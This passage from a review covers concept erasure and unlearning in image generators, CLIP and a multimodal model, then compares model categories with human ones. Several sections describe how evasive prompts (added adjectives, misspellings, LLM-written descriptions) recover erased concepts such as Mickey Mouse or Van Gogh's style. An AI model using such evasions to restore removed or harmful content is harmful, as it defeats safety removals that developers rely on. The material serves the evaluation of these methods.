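| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

After the methods erased "vehicle", the models drew cars and buses almost as reliably as before. In seven of the 11 categories, the share stayed above 80% with every method (the paper's text says eight, but its table supports seven). To a person, removing vehicles includes removing cars. The methods mostly changed the models' response to the word "vehicle", which a prompt for a car doesn't contain.

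Adding an adjective could also get around a removal. All six methods stopped the model from drawing "a bird", but it still drew "a red bird". Across prompts for each erased object and its variants, the object appeared in 23% to 34% of the pictures, compared with 93% before removal. The further a variant was from the erased phrase, the more often the model drew it.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its method finds the neurons most involved in generating a concept. "Cat" and "Cat on a Table" share seven of these neurons, while 17 are found only for "Cat" and 20 only for "Cat on a Table". Every picture of a cat on a table contains a cat, yet a developer who changed only the neurons found for "Cat" would miss most of those found for the longer phrase. The overlap depends on how the method selects neurons.

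Saha and colleagues had more success erasing an object's variants one after another than all at once. When they erased the variants of "teddy bear" one by one, none of the models drew a bear afterward. But a developer would need a list of variants, and each extra erasure could add to the damage elsewhere.

### "Vehicle" without cars

If a developer erases "car", it is not clear what should happen to "vehicle". Suppose the original model draws a car for nine in ten requests for a vehicle, and the treated model always draws a bus or a truck. A test that only checks whether the image shows a vehicle would find no change. The developer might also be satisfied, since the model can still draw vehicles and no longer draws cars when asked for one. But if the model can no longer draw buses either, the erasure has removed too much.

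Results for concepts that the methods should have kept suggest that this risk is real. CLIP detected the requested object in 92% of the original model's pictures, but in only 53% to 67% after erasure. Saha and colleagues found the largest losses close to the erased concept. For instance, after any of the methods erased "blue couch", the model failed to produce a blue chair. The same methods can also leave behind concepts they should have removed, such as a red bird. Rinberg and colleagues found a similar mix of leftover knowledge and side effects in language models.

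### Colours that move to another object

Erasing an object can make a model more likely to give that object's attributes to something else in the picture. In one example from Saha and colleagues, a bench disappeared and the bird next to it turned wooden. Their prompts named two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". The original model wrongly gave the attribute to the second object in 35% of the pictures. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%.

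In that example, the part of the network that linked "wooden" to a region of the picture now linked it to the bird. A model never trained on benches might also put the wood in the wrong place, so part of the increase could be a result of successful removal rather than damage. Only a comparison with a retrained model would settle this.

### Other dogs and other painters

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how much erasing a concept damages neighbouring ones, using 25 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classes form five groups, including one of five dog breeds and one of five large vehicles. For each class, the researchers generated 500 pictures and counted how often a classifier put the right class among its top five guesses.

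Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, reduced its score to zero. The scores of the other four breeds dropped significantly, while those of most vehicles, buildings and instruments stayed about the same. Erasing other classes gave a similar pattern, which matches the ripple curves of language models. The effect was also asymmetric, since erasing concept A could lower B's score more than erasing B lowered A's. A distance between concepts can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

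Two classes, the oboe and the bell cote (a small housing for church bells), got worse whatever Bui and colleagues erased. The original model had drawn them recognizably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others. Weakly learned concepts may be more fragile, but the result could also come from measuring damage by whether pictures are still recognizable. A well-drawn fire engine can get somewhat worse and still be recognizable, but the same decline could make a barely recognizable oboe unrecognizable. If so, the damage to distant classes is wider than the scores indicate. *TILDE* (2026) also notes that classifiers recognize only a limited set of concepts and do noticeably worse on generated pictures, which can be unnaturally smooth.

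Erasing an artist's style is harder to test because no reliable detector of artistic style exists. Bui and colleagues took five names that people often put in prompts and erased one at a time. Four were artists, including Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, and the fifth was a manga series, Ajin: Demi-Human. They measured how much the pictures changed using LPIPS, a score that is 0 for identical pictures. With their own method, the score was 0.80 for the erased name and 0.44 for the other four, so pictures in the styles they meant to keep changed more than half as much as pictures in the erased style. With an earlier method, the scores were 0.78 and 0.47.

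A picture can change and still be in the right style, so these numbers don't measure how much of Kinkade's style survives when McKernan's is erased. The five artists also weren't chosen for their similarity, and it would probably be harder to erase Monet's style without damaging Renoir's.

### Choosing what to draw instead

Bui and colleagues describe many erasure methods with one general loss:

loss = ‖e(erased) − e₀(replacement)‖² + ‖e(neutral) − e₀(neutral)‖²

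The first term makes the model respond to the unwanted prompt as the original model would respond to a replacement prompt. The second keeps the model's response to a neutral prompt unchanged. Earlier methods used the same replacement, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt, for every unwanted concept. When η is 0, ESD's target is also the empty-prompt prediction.

Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements for the same erased class. A synonym did the least damage to other classes, but it also removed the least, since a "waste collection vehicle" is still a garbage truck. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Among the replacements that weren't synonyms, a close relative, such as a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved other classes best, probably because it requires a smaller change to the model.

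During training, their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a replacement among blends of concepts. It looks for a blend that the erasure strongly affects, which suggests the two are closely related, but that still looks different from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. They tested it on ten dissimilar classes, including a fish, a church and a parachute, and erased five at a time.

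| Method | Erased class missing from the top five guesses | Kept class among the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 100% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

The older methods did a lot of damage to the kept classes, even though these were not closely related to the erased ones. This is hard to reconcile with the local pattern from the single erasures, probably because erasing five classes at once changes the model much more. AGE avoided nearly all of this damage, which means that much of it came from the choice of replacement.

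*AutoAnchor* (2026) also chooses the replacement automatically. To erase "Porsche", it starts with ten concepts, including car, Ferrari, truck and Porsche itself. It groups them by their embeddings, discards the group that contains Porsche, then averages the rest and refines the result.

A good replacement makes the removal more selective but not more thorough. A model that draws a moving van when asked for a garbage truck has learned a new meaning for the phrase, but it may still be able to draw a garbage truck if the prompt describes one.

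### Letting a language model write the test

In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) used language models to write such descriptions and to misspell the erased name. After ESD erased Mickey Mouse, CLIP classified 0% of the pictures from the plain prompt as him. All the evasive prompts raised that rate, half of them by about 30 percentage points. After another method, Receler, erased Van Gogh's style, some evasive prompts raised the rate by 60 to 80 points. CLIP had to choose between the target and ten similar concepts, so some of these pictures may have been counted only because they looked more like the target than like the alternatives. Still, the result matches the leaks after the Harry Potter removal.

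In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways erasure could work. It could make the model less likely to generate the concept at all, or it could interfere with how the prompt guides the model, which is much closer to suppression. They also found a tension between keeping side effects small and resisting adversarial prompts, so a developer may have to accept more damage to neighbouring concepts to get a removal that lasts.

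The tool that Yeats and colleagues built also checks for damage to related concepts. A language model lists ten concepts close to the target and ranks them by similarity, and the tool compares 30 pictures of each from before and after the erasure. When they erased "Formula 1 car", the concepts ranked closest tended to change most, and rankings from more capable language models matched the damage more closely. With only ten concepts, though, a correlation can depend heavily on one or two of them.

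Mahan, Yeats and colleagues extended the tool in *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*, published in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), a collection of workshop papers from the computer vision conference CVPR. The language model now lists several kinds of related concept separately. For Star Wars, it lists "film series" as a broader concept and Star Trek as a sibling. It also separates parts that belong only to the target, such as lightsabers, from shared parts, such as spaceships. A developer would want to remove the unique parts and keep the shared ones, but a single measure of similarity can't distinguish them.

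Mahan and colleagues also used the lists in training. When they removed subjects from a language model with NPO, adding siblings to the retain set protected most other related concepts but weakened the removal. Li and colleagues had found the same trade-off with biology texts.

### Removing one concept from a picture that contains several

A photograph of an airplane also shows sky and perhaps a runway. If a developer uses it as an example of what to forget, the removal may affect all three concepts, much as woven biographies linked unrelated facts in language models. In *ICED*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to separate such concepts in CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into vectors and labels a picture with the text whose vector is closest.

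ICED first uses ChatGPT to list what the pictures to be forgotten contain. It then writes each picture's vector as a sum of the vectors for these words, with weights that are never negative and mostly zero. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that every direction is named in advance. If a picture is written as 0.5 airplane + 0.3 sky + 0.2 runway, ICED sets the weight for airplane and its synonyms to zero and trains the image encoder to produce a vector close to what is left. A second loss term weakens the link between the reconstructed content and the rest of the vector, and a third protects the labels of retained pictures.

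Lin and colleagues prove that deleting a concept with weight w lowers the score for its own label by at least αw and changes the score for another label by at most ηw, where α and η measure how closely each label matches the deleted concept. For example, if w = 0.5 and α = 0.9, deleting "airplane" lowers its score by at least 0.45. The score for "sky" changes by at most 0.05 if its η is 0.1, but the score for "helicopter" could change by 0.35 if its η is 0.7. This is the same overlap problem as with projected directions in language models, and naming the directions doesn't solve it. The proof covers only deletion from the vector, and the trained encoder may behave differently.

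In one test, the box turtle class was removed from the RN50 version of CLIP. The related classes are three others from the same broader group. ObjectNet is a separate collection of object photographs.

| Method | Box turtle | Related classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 48.7% | 25.8% |
| CLIP-LIP | 37.0% | 52.8% | 25.8% |
| TIFS | 0.0% | 44.7% | 17.0% |
| ICED | 1.2% | 50.7% | 20.9% |

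ICED removed nearly all of the target and kept the related classes, but those were also the classes it was trained to preserve. The test therefore shows that a developer can protect related classes they have listed, but gives little evidence about unlisted ones. On ObjectNet, which ICED did not train on, the model lost about a fifth of its accuracy. On the larger RN101 version, CLIP-LIP removed the box turtle equally well, and ICED's overall lead was small.

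That overall score is a weak guide to whether a concept was removed, because forgetting is only one part of it. When Lin and colleagues used CLIP-LIP to try to remove airplanes from RN50, the model's accuracy on airplanes rose from 54.1% to 67.8%, but the method still scored 82 out of 100.

Leaving out parts of the loss gives better evidence for splitting the pictures. In the airplane test, ICED without the term that preserves the rest of each picture scored 41.8% on ImageNet, which it had not trained on. With the term, it scored 52.0%, close to the original model's 53.8%. So protecting the sky and the runway helped the model keep other knowledge. The main evidence that the model still recognizes the sky in an airplane picture is a few illustrations.

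### Knowledge holes in models that read pictures

Other models take a picture and a question and write an answer. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks in one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, for the kind of hidden damage that Ko and colleagues had found in text-only models. The team removed harmful answers from the model with 6,128 unsafe picture-question pairs, and used school science questions as the retain set.

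Ko and colleagues had started from keywords, whereas You and colleagues copied the form of the harmful answers. They wrote tasks on harmless topics that used the same general patterns, such as step-by-step instructions, and the same short phrases, such as "fill A with B". A request for a recipe could share both with instructions for making a weapon.

After RMU, the average grade for these answers fell by more than 79%, while scores on three standard tests of picture understanding fell only modestly. The grades run from 1 to 10, so the average could not have fallen by more than 90%. The second method, which trains the model to prefer safe replies, also caused severe losses. As in language models, the standard tests did not detect most of the damage.

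But these failures differ from the loss of introductory virology along with bioweapons, because their topics had nothing to do with the forget set. The removal seems to have damaged a way of answering. RMU acts on words such as "first" and "then" as much as on the harmful content. This doesn't depend on images, so a text-only model could well have the same problem.

SPAR, the remedy that You and colleagues propose, tries to leave these patterns out of the removal. It finds the most common directions in the activations of a separate, frozen model and filters them out before computing the forget loss. It also trains the model on the sentence structure of the forget texts, without the harmful content, by masking the content words and blanking the picture. SPAR restored over 98% of the original answer quality, while standard methods kept less than half, and none of the test attacks produced a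 harmful answer. However, the test favours the method because both use patterns from the same forget answers. It doesn't show whether SPAR would also preserve answers to harmless questions on topics close to the harmful ones.

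## How models' categories compare with human categories

A removal method can follow a human category only if the model groups things roughly as people do. After developers erased "vehicle" from image models, the models still drew cars, so the method had changed something narrower than the category the developers had in mind. Psychologists have studied human categories for half a century, and researchers can now test models against some of the data from those studies.

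### How people sort things

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, even though all of them meet its dictionary definition. In 1975, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had 209 English speakers rate 565 items in ten categories from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) summarises the findings. People rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases. Typicality also predicts behaviour. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, and they learn a new category faster from typical members. They are also readier to believe that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they hear that robins have it than if they hear that penguins do.

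Rosch's prototype theory holds that people organise a category around its best examples rather than around features that every member shares. In 1978, McCloskey and Glucksberg found that membership itself can be a matter of degree. For example, a dress is clearly clothing, but a Band-Aid is a doubtful case.

Critics accepted the typicality ratings but questioned prototype theory. In exemplar theory, people store individual instances rather than a prototype, and compare new things with those. A robin can then seem typical because it resembles many remembered birds. In the 1980s, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of the category than others, although every whole number is either odd or not. Similarly, a penguin is a poor example of a bird, but hardly anyone doubts that it is one. Typicality ratings therefore don't prove that a category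 has an unclear boundary.

Rosch and her colleagues also found that people favour a middle level of generality, usually calling a Labrador a dog rather than an animal or a Labrador. Members of a basic-level category, such as dogs, look alike and share many properties, while members of a broader category, such as animals, share far fewer. Developers who want to remove biology or vehicles from a model are working with broad categories.

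People tend to draw sharper boundaries around kinds of animal than around manufactured objects. The usual explanation is that nature leaves gaps between species, whereas a manufacturer can make something halfway between a plate and a bowl. *Blending Boundaries* (Singh, Taliaferro and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about objects. Participants saw pictures of one household object turning into another over seven steps and chose between two names at each step. They were far more consistent about where a teapot became a mug, which happens when the spout disappears, than about how deep a plate has to be to count as a bowl. All the objects were manufactured, so the difference here depended on whether an all-or-nothing feature marked the boundary. Academic subjects are probably more like plates and bowls, because no single feature separates virology from immunology.

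### How researchers measure a model's categories

To find a model's categories, researchers start with a vector for each item. If the item is a word, they can take its vector from the input layer, where it is the same in every context, or they can put the word in a sentence such as "This is a robin" and take the activations from a later layer.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, so that each vector lies close to the average of its group. Researchers compare these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

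To compare typicality, researchers compute the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for the category name, then correlate the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. Suppose the cosine with "bird" is 0.6 for "robin", 0.5 for "eagle" and 0.3 for "penguin". If people rank the three in the same order, the rank correlation is 1, regardless of the size of the gaps.

In another common test, people pick the odd one out of three items. For a model, researchers find the two items with the most similar vectors and count the third as its choice. The test shows which items seem alike, but not where any category ends.

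### Broad agreement and weak typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models with the classic ratings. They digitised three datasets, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, with 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoders such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which predict the next token. Others were encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once to represent it. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the test requires access to internal vectors.

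All the models grouped the items better than chance. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for input-layer vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In English, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

However, the input-layer figure is doubtful. The paper's table of input-layer scores by dataset has no AMI above 0.29, and most of the Llama and Qwen models score below 0.1. The table also gives negative values for a related measure that can't be negative, so some of its columns may be mislabelled. The evidence for broad agreement therefore comes mainly from the best layers, where the match is still only partial.

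Typicality matched much less well. The table gives the rank correlations for input-layer vectors on the three datasets.

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Text encoder of CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
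| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The layers that separated categories best often matched human typicality judgments less well. In BERT-large's best layer for grouping, the correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. A layer can evidently group penguins with other birds without representing them as less typical.

The paper is inconsistent about what these correlations measure. Its text describes closeness to the category name, but the table captions describe closeness to the centre of a group of vectors. According to the captions, higher human scores also mean less typical items. A positive correlation would then indicate disagreement, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the scales.

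Testing only input-layer vectors can also understate the information a model has about a word. Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, as when RoBERTa reads "ostrich" as "ostr" and "ich", and the average of the two vectors may contain little information about birds until later layers combine the pieces. Shani and colleagues report that differences in tokenization don't explain their results. But Misra and colleagues found a closer match when they compared Rosch's 1975 ratings with models' predictions instead. For every item, they computed how likely each model was to name the category, for example by completing "A robin is a" with "bird". The correlations with typicality ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 across a set of models that included GPT-2. A model that only counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the neural networks, so part of the match reflects common phrases.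 Larger models mostly did better, unlike in Shani and colleagues' test.

Models acquire the broad categories early in training. Shani and colleagues followed the language model OLMo-7B through 57 stages of training, and its AMI with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. The score then improved slowly, while the best match to human categories moved from layer 29 to layer 23. A category's place in the network can therefore shift during training with little change in how well the model separates it.

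### Compression and lost detail

Shani and colleagues argue that models and people make a different trade-off between brevity and detail. The word "bird" covers thousands of species, which is economical, but it leaves out how they differ. They score a grouping with

L = complexity + β · distortion

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) · Σ n_c log₂ n_c

distortion = (1/n) · Σ ‖e − (average vector of the item's group)‖²

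n is the number of items, n_c is the size of group c, and e is an item's vector. Complexity measures how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. Distortion measures how spread out each group is. The constant β, set to 1, sets their relative weight. A lower L counts as a better trade-off.

For eight items in two groups of four, the first term of the complexity is log₂ 8 = 3. Each group contributes 4 · log₂ 4 = 8 to the sum, so the second term is 16/8 = 2. The complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because knowing an item's group halves the number of items it could be.

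To see how distortion enters, place the eight items on a line at 0, 0, 1, 1, 10, 10, 11 and 11.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 0 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| The four near 0 and the four near 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Every item alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The items at 0 and 10, and the items at 1 and 11 | 1 | 25 | 26 |

Shani and colleagues found a lower L for the k-means groups than for the human categories at every number of groups they tried. They conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

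The comparison favored the models. People's ratings don't come with vectors, so the spread of a human category has to be measured in a model's space, and k-means searches for the groups with the least spread in that same space. A human category based on other principles scores poorly, as in the last row of the table, however useful it is. The result confirms that human categories aren't the tightest groups in a model's space, which the imperfect AMI scores had already indicated, but it doesn't measure how efficiently people store concepts.

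The score is also a weak indicator of a model's abilities. Across 13 instruction-tuned models, L had no significant correlation with accuracy on the MMLU exam (r = −0.20).

### Different features for different categories

All these measures assume that one set of features, with fixed weights, determines how alike any two things are. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) tested this assumption in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, using VGG-19, an image classifier that describes each picture with 4,096 numbers, or features, in its second-to-last layer. They had 120 pictures for each of five categories and people's ratings of how similar the pictures in each category were. For each category, they searched for the subset of features that best reproduced the ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's similarities explained.

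| Category | All features | Selected features | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 34% | 60% | 869 |
| Transportation | 29% | 48% | 743 |
| Fruits | 8% | 19% | 626 |
| Furniture | 7% | 19% | 703 |
| Vegetables | 10% | 22% | 543 |

The measured improvements are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the features and measured the fit on the same pictures. They did so because an earlier study had already shown that the method improves predictions on data that wasn't used to choose the features.

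Only one feature was useful for all five categories, and about 1,500 were useful for none. Five random selections of these sizes would share about half a feature on average, so a single shared feature is close to what chance would produce, though Bavaresco and colleagues call it striking. Most pairs of categories also overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Animals and transportation had an overlap of 0.19 on the study's scale from 0 to 1, while random sets of the same sizes (869 and 743 features) would share about 158 features, an overlap of 0.20. The paper puts the level expected by chance at 0.04 to 0.1, which is too low for sets of this size. Only fruits and vegetables clearly overlapped more than expected by chance, at 0.28 compared with about 0.14.

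A second experiment makes it unlikely that the overlap was at chance level because the selection was mostly noise. The researchers divided each category's pairs of pictures into a similar half and a dissimilar half, split each half randomly in two, and selected features separately for each part. The features selected from the two parts of the similar half overlapped by 0.59 to 0.69, while those selected from similar and dissimilar pairs overlapped by only 0.21 to 0.37. So even within one category, the useful features depend on which pictures are being compared. People may look at overall body shape when comparing a gorilla with a zebra, but at the face when comparing it with another primate.

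A single fixed distance can't represent human similarity judgments if people weigh features differently in different subjects. Suppose a model records only sweetness and size, and people compare fruits by sweetness and furniture by size. Equal weights would make a grape and a watermelon too different, and extra weight on sweetness would make a stool and a wardrobe too similar. The ripple curves in RippleBench put every topic on one scale of distance, so the same distance could correspond to a close relationship in one subject and a loose one in another.

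The selected features predict which animals look alike to people, but they aren't necessarily where the network stores a category. The study didn't delete them to test whether the network could still recognise an animal.

### Evidence for convergence

Other researchers emphasise how similar models and people are. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and Wen (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from language models and from models that also process images. They summarised the judgements with 66 dimensions, which people could interpret. The models' object representations also resembled activity in several visual areas of the brain.

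Dimensions that people can interpret may still differ from the ones people use. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among objects with 20 million choices generated from the image classifier VGG-16. The human choices reduced to 68 dimensions and the model's to 70. Many of the model's dimensions seemed familiar, such as "food-related", "round" and "green". But the human dimensions mostly concerned what a thing is, while many of the model's concerned how it looks or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Four other networks had the same visual bias. People and models can therefore often pick the same odd one out for different reasons, and they may disagree about objects that look alike but belong to different kinds.

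Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that how well an image model matches people depends on how general the comparison is. They collected people's odd-one-out choices at three levels of generality. Guessing would match those choices 33% of the time.

| Pictures compared | Agreement among people | Models before extra training | Models after it |
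|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| From within one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Across a class boundary | 89.2% | 82.0–93.7% for classifiers and image–text models | Up to 93.2% |

Before the extra training, many models were as good as people at picking out which of three pictures belonged to a different class from the other two. They were much worse at broad groupings. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. If image generators have the same weakness, that may partly explain why removing "vehicle" left the cars in place.

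The extra training taught the models to imitate human judgements, using a teacher model that the researchers had fitted to a smaller set of real choices. On broad groupings, the models then scored above the level of agreement among people, which is possible because the test compares them with the majority answer. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar and difficult pictures, so the broad human groupings seem to capture something useful about the world. But before the extra training, models trained in different ways had represented pictures quite differently, and the human data brought them closer together.

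How closely language models match people depends on which properties of a concept researchers test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* Both came close to people on properties such as emotion, but not on how things feel or how people move when using them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the preprint links to its training on images, so current models trained on images may have narrowed the gap further.

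### Two hypotheses about why models might converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect models' categories to match human ones. It holds that a short summary captures most of what matters about a physical system from a distance, as temperature does for the molecules of a gas. It also holds that human concepts are such summaries, and that many different learning systems should discover the same ones. If so, a model would learn the concept of a tree because it is useful for describing the world, whether or not anyone had taught it the word.

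The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is mainly about agreement between models. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the idea is that pictures and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, and that models' representations of it converge as the models improve. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

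Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width or depth even when the networks are no more alike. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that one model's representation of a robin might be compared with another's representation of a teapot, and counting only the similarity above the shuffled level. After the correction, the increase in similarity of overall structure largely disappeared. Models still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only in a measure of shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*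 (2026) cautions that the local and overall measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

Two models can rank concepts in the same order of similarity and still have different category boundaries. For example, a sparrow and a penguin might be at distances 1 and 2 from a robin in one model, but at distances 1 and 10 in another. A developer who removed everything within distance 5 of the robin would remove the penguin only from the first model.

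*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to the evidence, the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, we can't tell from correlation whether it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow at dusk" and is always right. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in a task. The difference matters for removal because deleting the representation could also affect how the network responds to cows.

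### Where the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible. A language model could separate birds from furniture and place "robin" nearest to "sparrow" and "wren", but still place "penguin" as close to "bird" as "robin" is, perhaps because writers seldom mention that robins are birds. Such a model would match human judgements well on broad categories and nearest neighbours but poorly on typicality.

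Findings conflict on whether larger models become more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that an image model's size had essentially no effect on how well it matched human judgements, while its training data and objective had a large effect. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. The lack of a size effect counts against the idea that scale alone leads to human concepts. It doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, since models could become more like each other without becoming more like people.

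Findings on language models also differ. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that when models infer a concept from context, their representations converge on a shared structure that predicts human judgements well. Shani and colleagues found only a weak match with human judgements of typicality. The two studies used different tasks and judgements, and the easiest way to resolve the disagreement would be to run both tests on the same models and words.

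Language models learn from human writing and image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so even strong agreement with people wouldn't establish that models find natural categories on their own. A model trained without labels is a better test. In the table above, DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, had the best score on broad groupings before the extra training (57.4%), while a classifier trained on labels had the lowest. This is some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, although people took the pictures, so human choices still influenced the training data. A concept that models and people share also may not be separable from related concepts inside the network. For example, medicine and biology can both be natural categories and still depend on the same features.

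### Whose categories?

Comparisons like these need a human standard, but people disagree with one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues' participants agreed on broad groupings only 61.9% of the time. Rosch's ratings of toys, weapons and vehicles come from American English in the 1970s, while models learn mostly from much later text, so part of the mismatch may reflect changes in the world or in people since then. Shani and colleagues also tested Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, but they machine-translated the items, so their test assumed that speakers of those languages divide things up as the original English speakers did.

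That assumption fails for some everyday objects. Singh and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which speakers of English, Hebrew and Japanese judged the similarity of drinking vessels almost identically but named them differently. English speakers called a vessel a glass only if it was made of glass. Hebrew speakers went by shape and called both glasses and paper cups "cos". Two groups can therefore agree on every odd-one-out question and still draw their category boundaries in different places, and the same could be true of a model and a person.

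In Singh and colleagues' experiment, 24 English speakers and 21 Mandarin speakers put the boundary between a teapot and a mug in the same place, but the two groups differed on the boundary between a plate and a bowl. The difference was small, averaging about an eighth of a step if the reported interval of 0.07 to 0.18 is in steps of the seven-step series. The researchers had chosen these objects because an earlier test suggested that the boundaries differed, so the experiment doesn't show how common such differences are.

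Another 24 people, who had learned Mandarin first and English later, used the same boundary in both languages. It matched the Mandarin speakers' boundary and differed from the one used by people who spoke only English. So even fluent English speakers don't all use the same boundary for "bowl". The researchers also trained a small neural network on pictures with labels in both languages, and it too developed one boundary for both. A model that learns from many languages might do something similar, and its category then wouldn't exactly match that of any single group of speakers.

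Categories also depend on purpose. A biologist would group the smallpox virus with other viruses and ricin with other plant proteins, while a biosecurity official would group the two together because both could serve as weapons. Neither grouping is wrong, but the official's doesn't follow the similarities that most of these studies measure. Texts on arms control discuss such agents together, so a language model may well have learned the official's category. But the case for natural abstractions is much stronger for "virus" than for "weapon", and a request to remove dangerous knowledge depends on the category "weapon".

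## Internal features that do not follow human topics

Comparing whole categories shows which things a model treats as alike. To remove a subject from a network, a developer also needs to know what the network's internal parts respond to. Many respond to something broader or narrower than any topic people would name, or to something that spans several topics.

### Concepts in single units

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network processes examples of the concept, which the paper calls coactivation. It must also play the concept's functional role, so that removing or altering it changes what the network can do with the concept. If a part represented addition, it would be active whenever the network added numbers, and without it the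 network would fail at sums it could do before.

Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. An image classifier trained for one task can learn another from little extra data, so it must have learned more than the quirks of its first dataset. Researchers have also found directions in classifiers' activations that match human concepts and affect the output. The direction for the colour red, for example, affects whether a classifier labels an image as a fire engine. But noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so classifiers also rely on patterns that people ignore. Some of these patterns are useful. A sweater's texture, for example, is a reliable clue that people hardly use. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

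He is much more doubtful that networks hold human concepts in single units. One popular method, activation maximization, computes a picture that makes a unit as active as possible. Three runs on the same unit with slightly different settings produced shapes like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A researcher who made only the first picture might have called the unit a cat detector.

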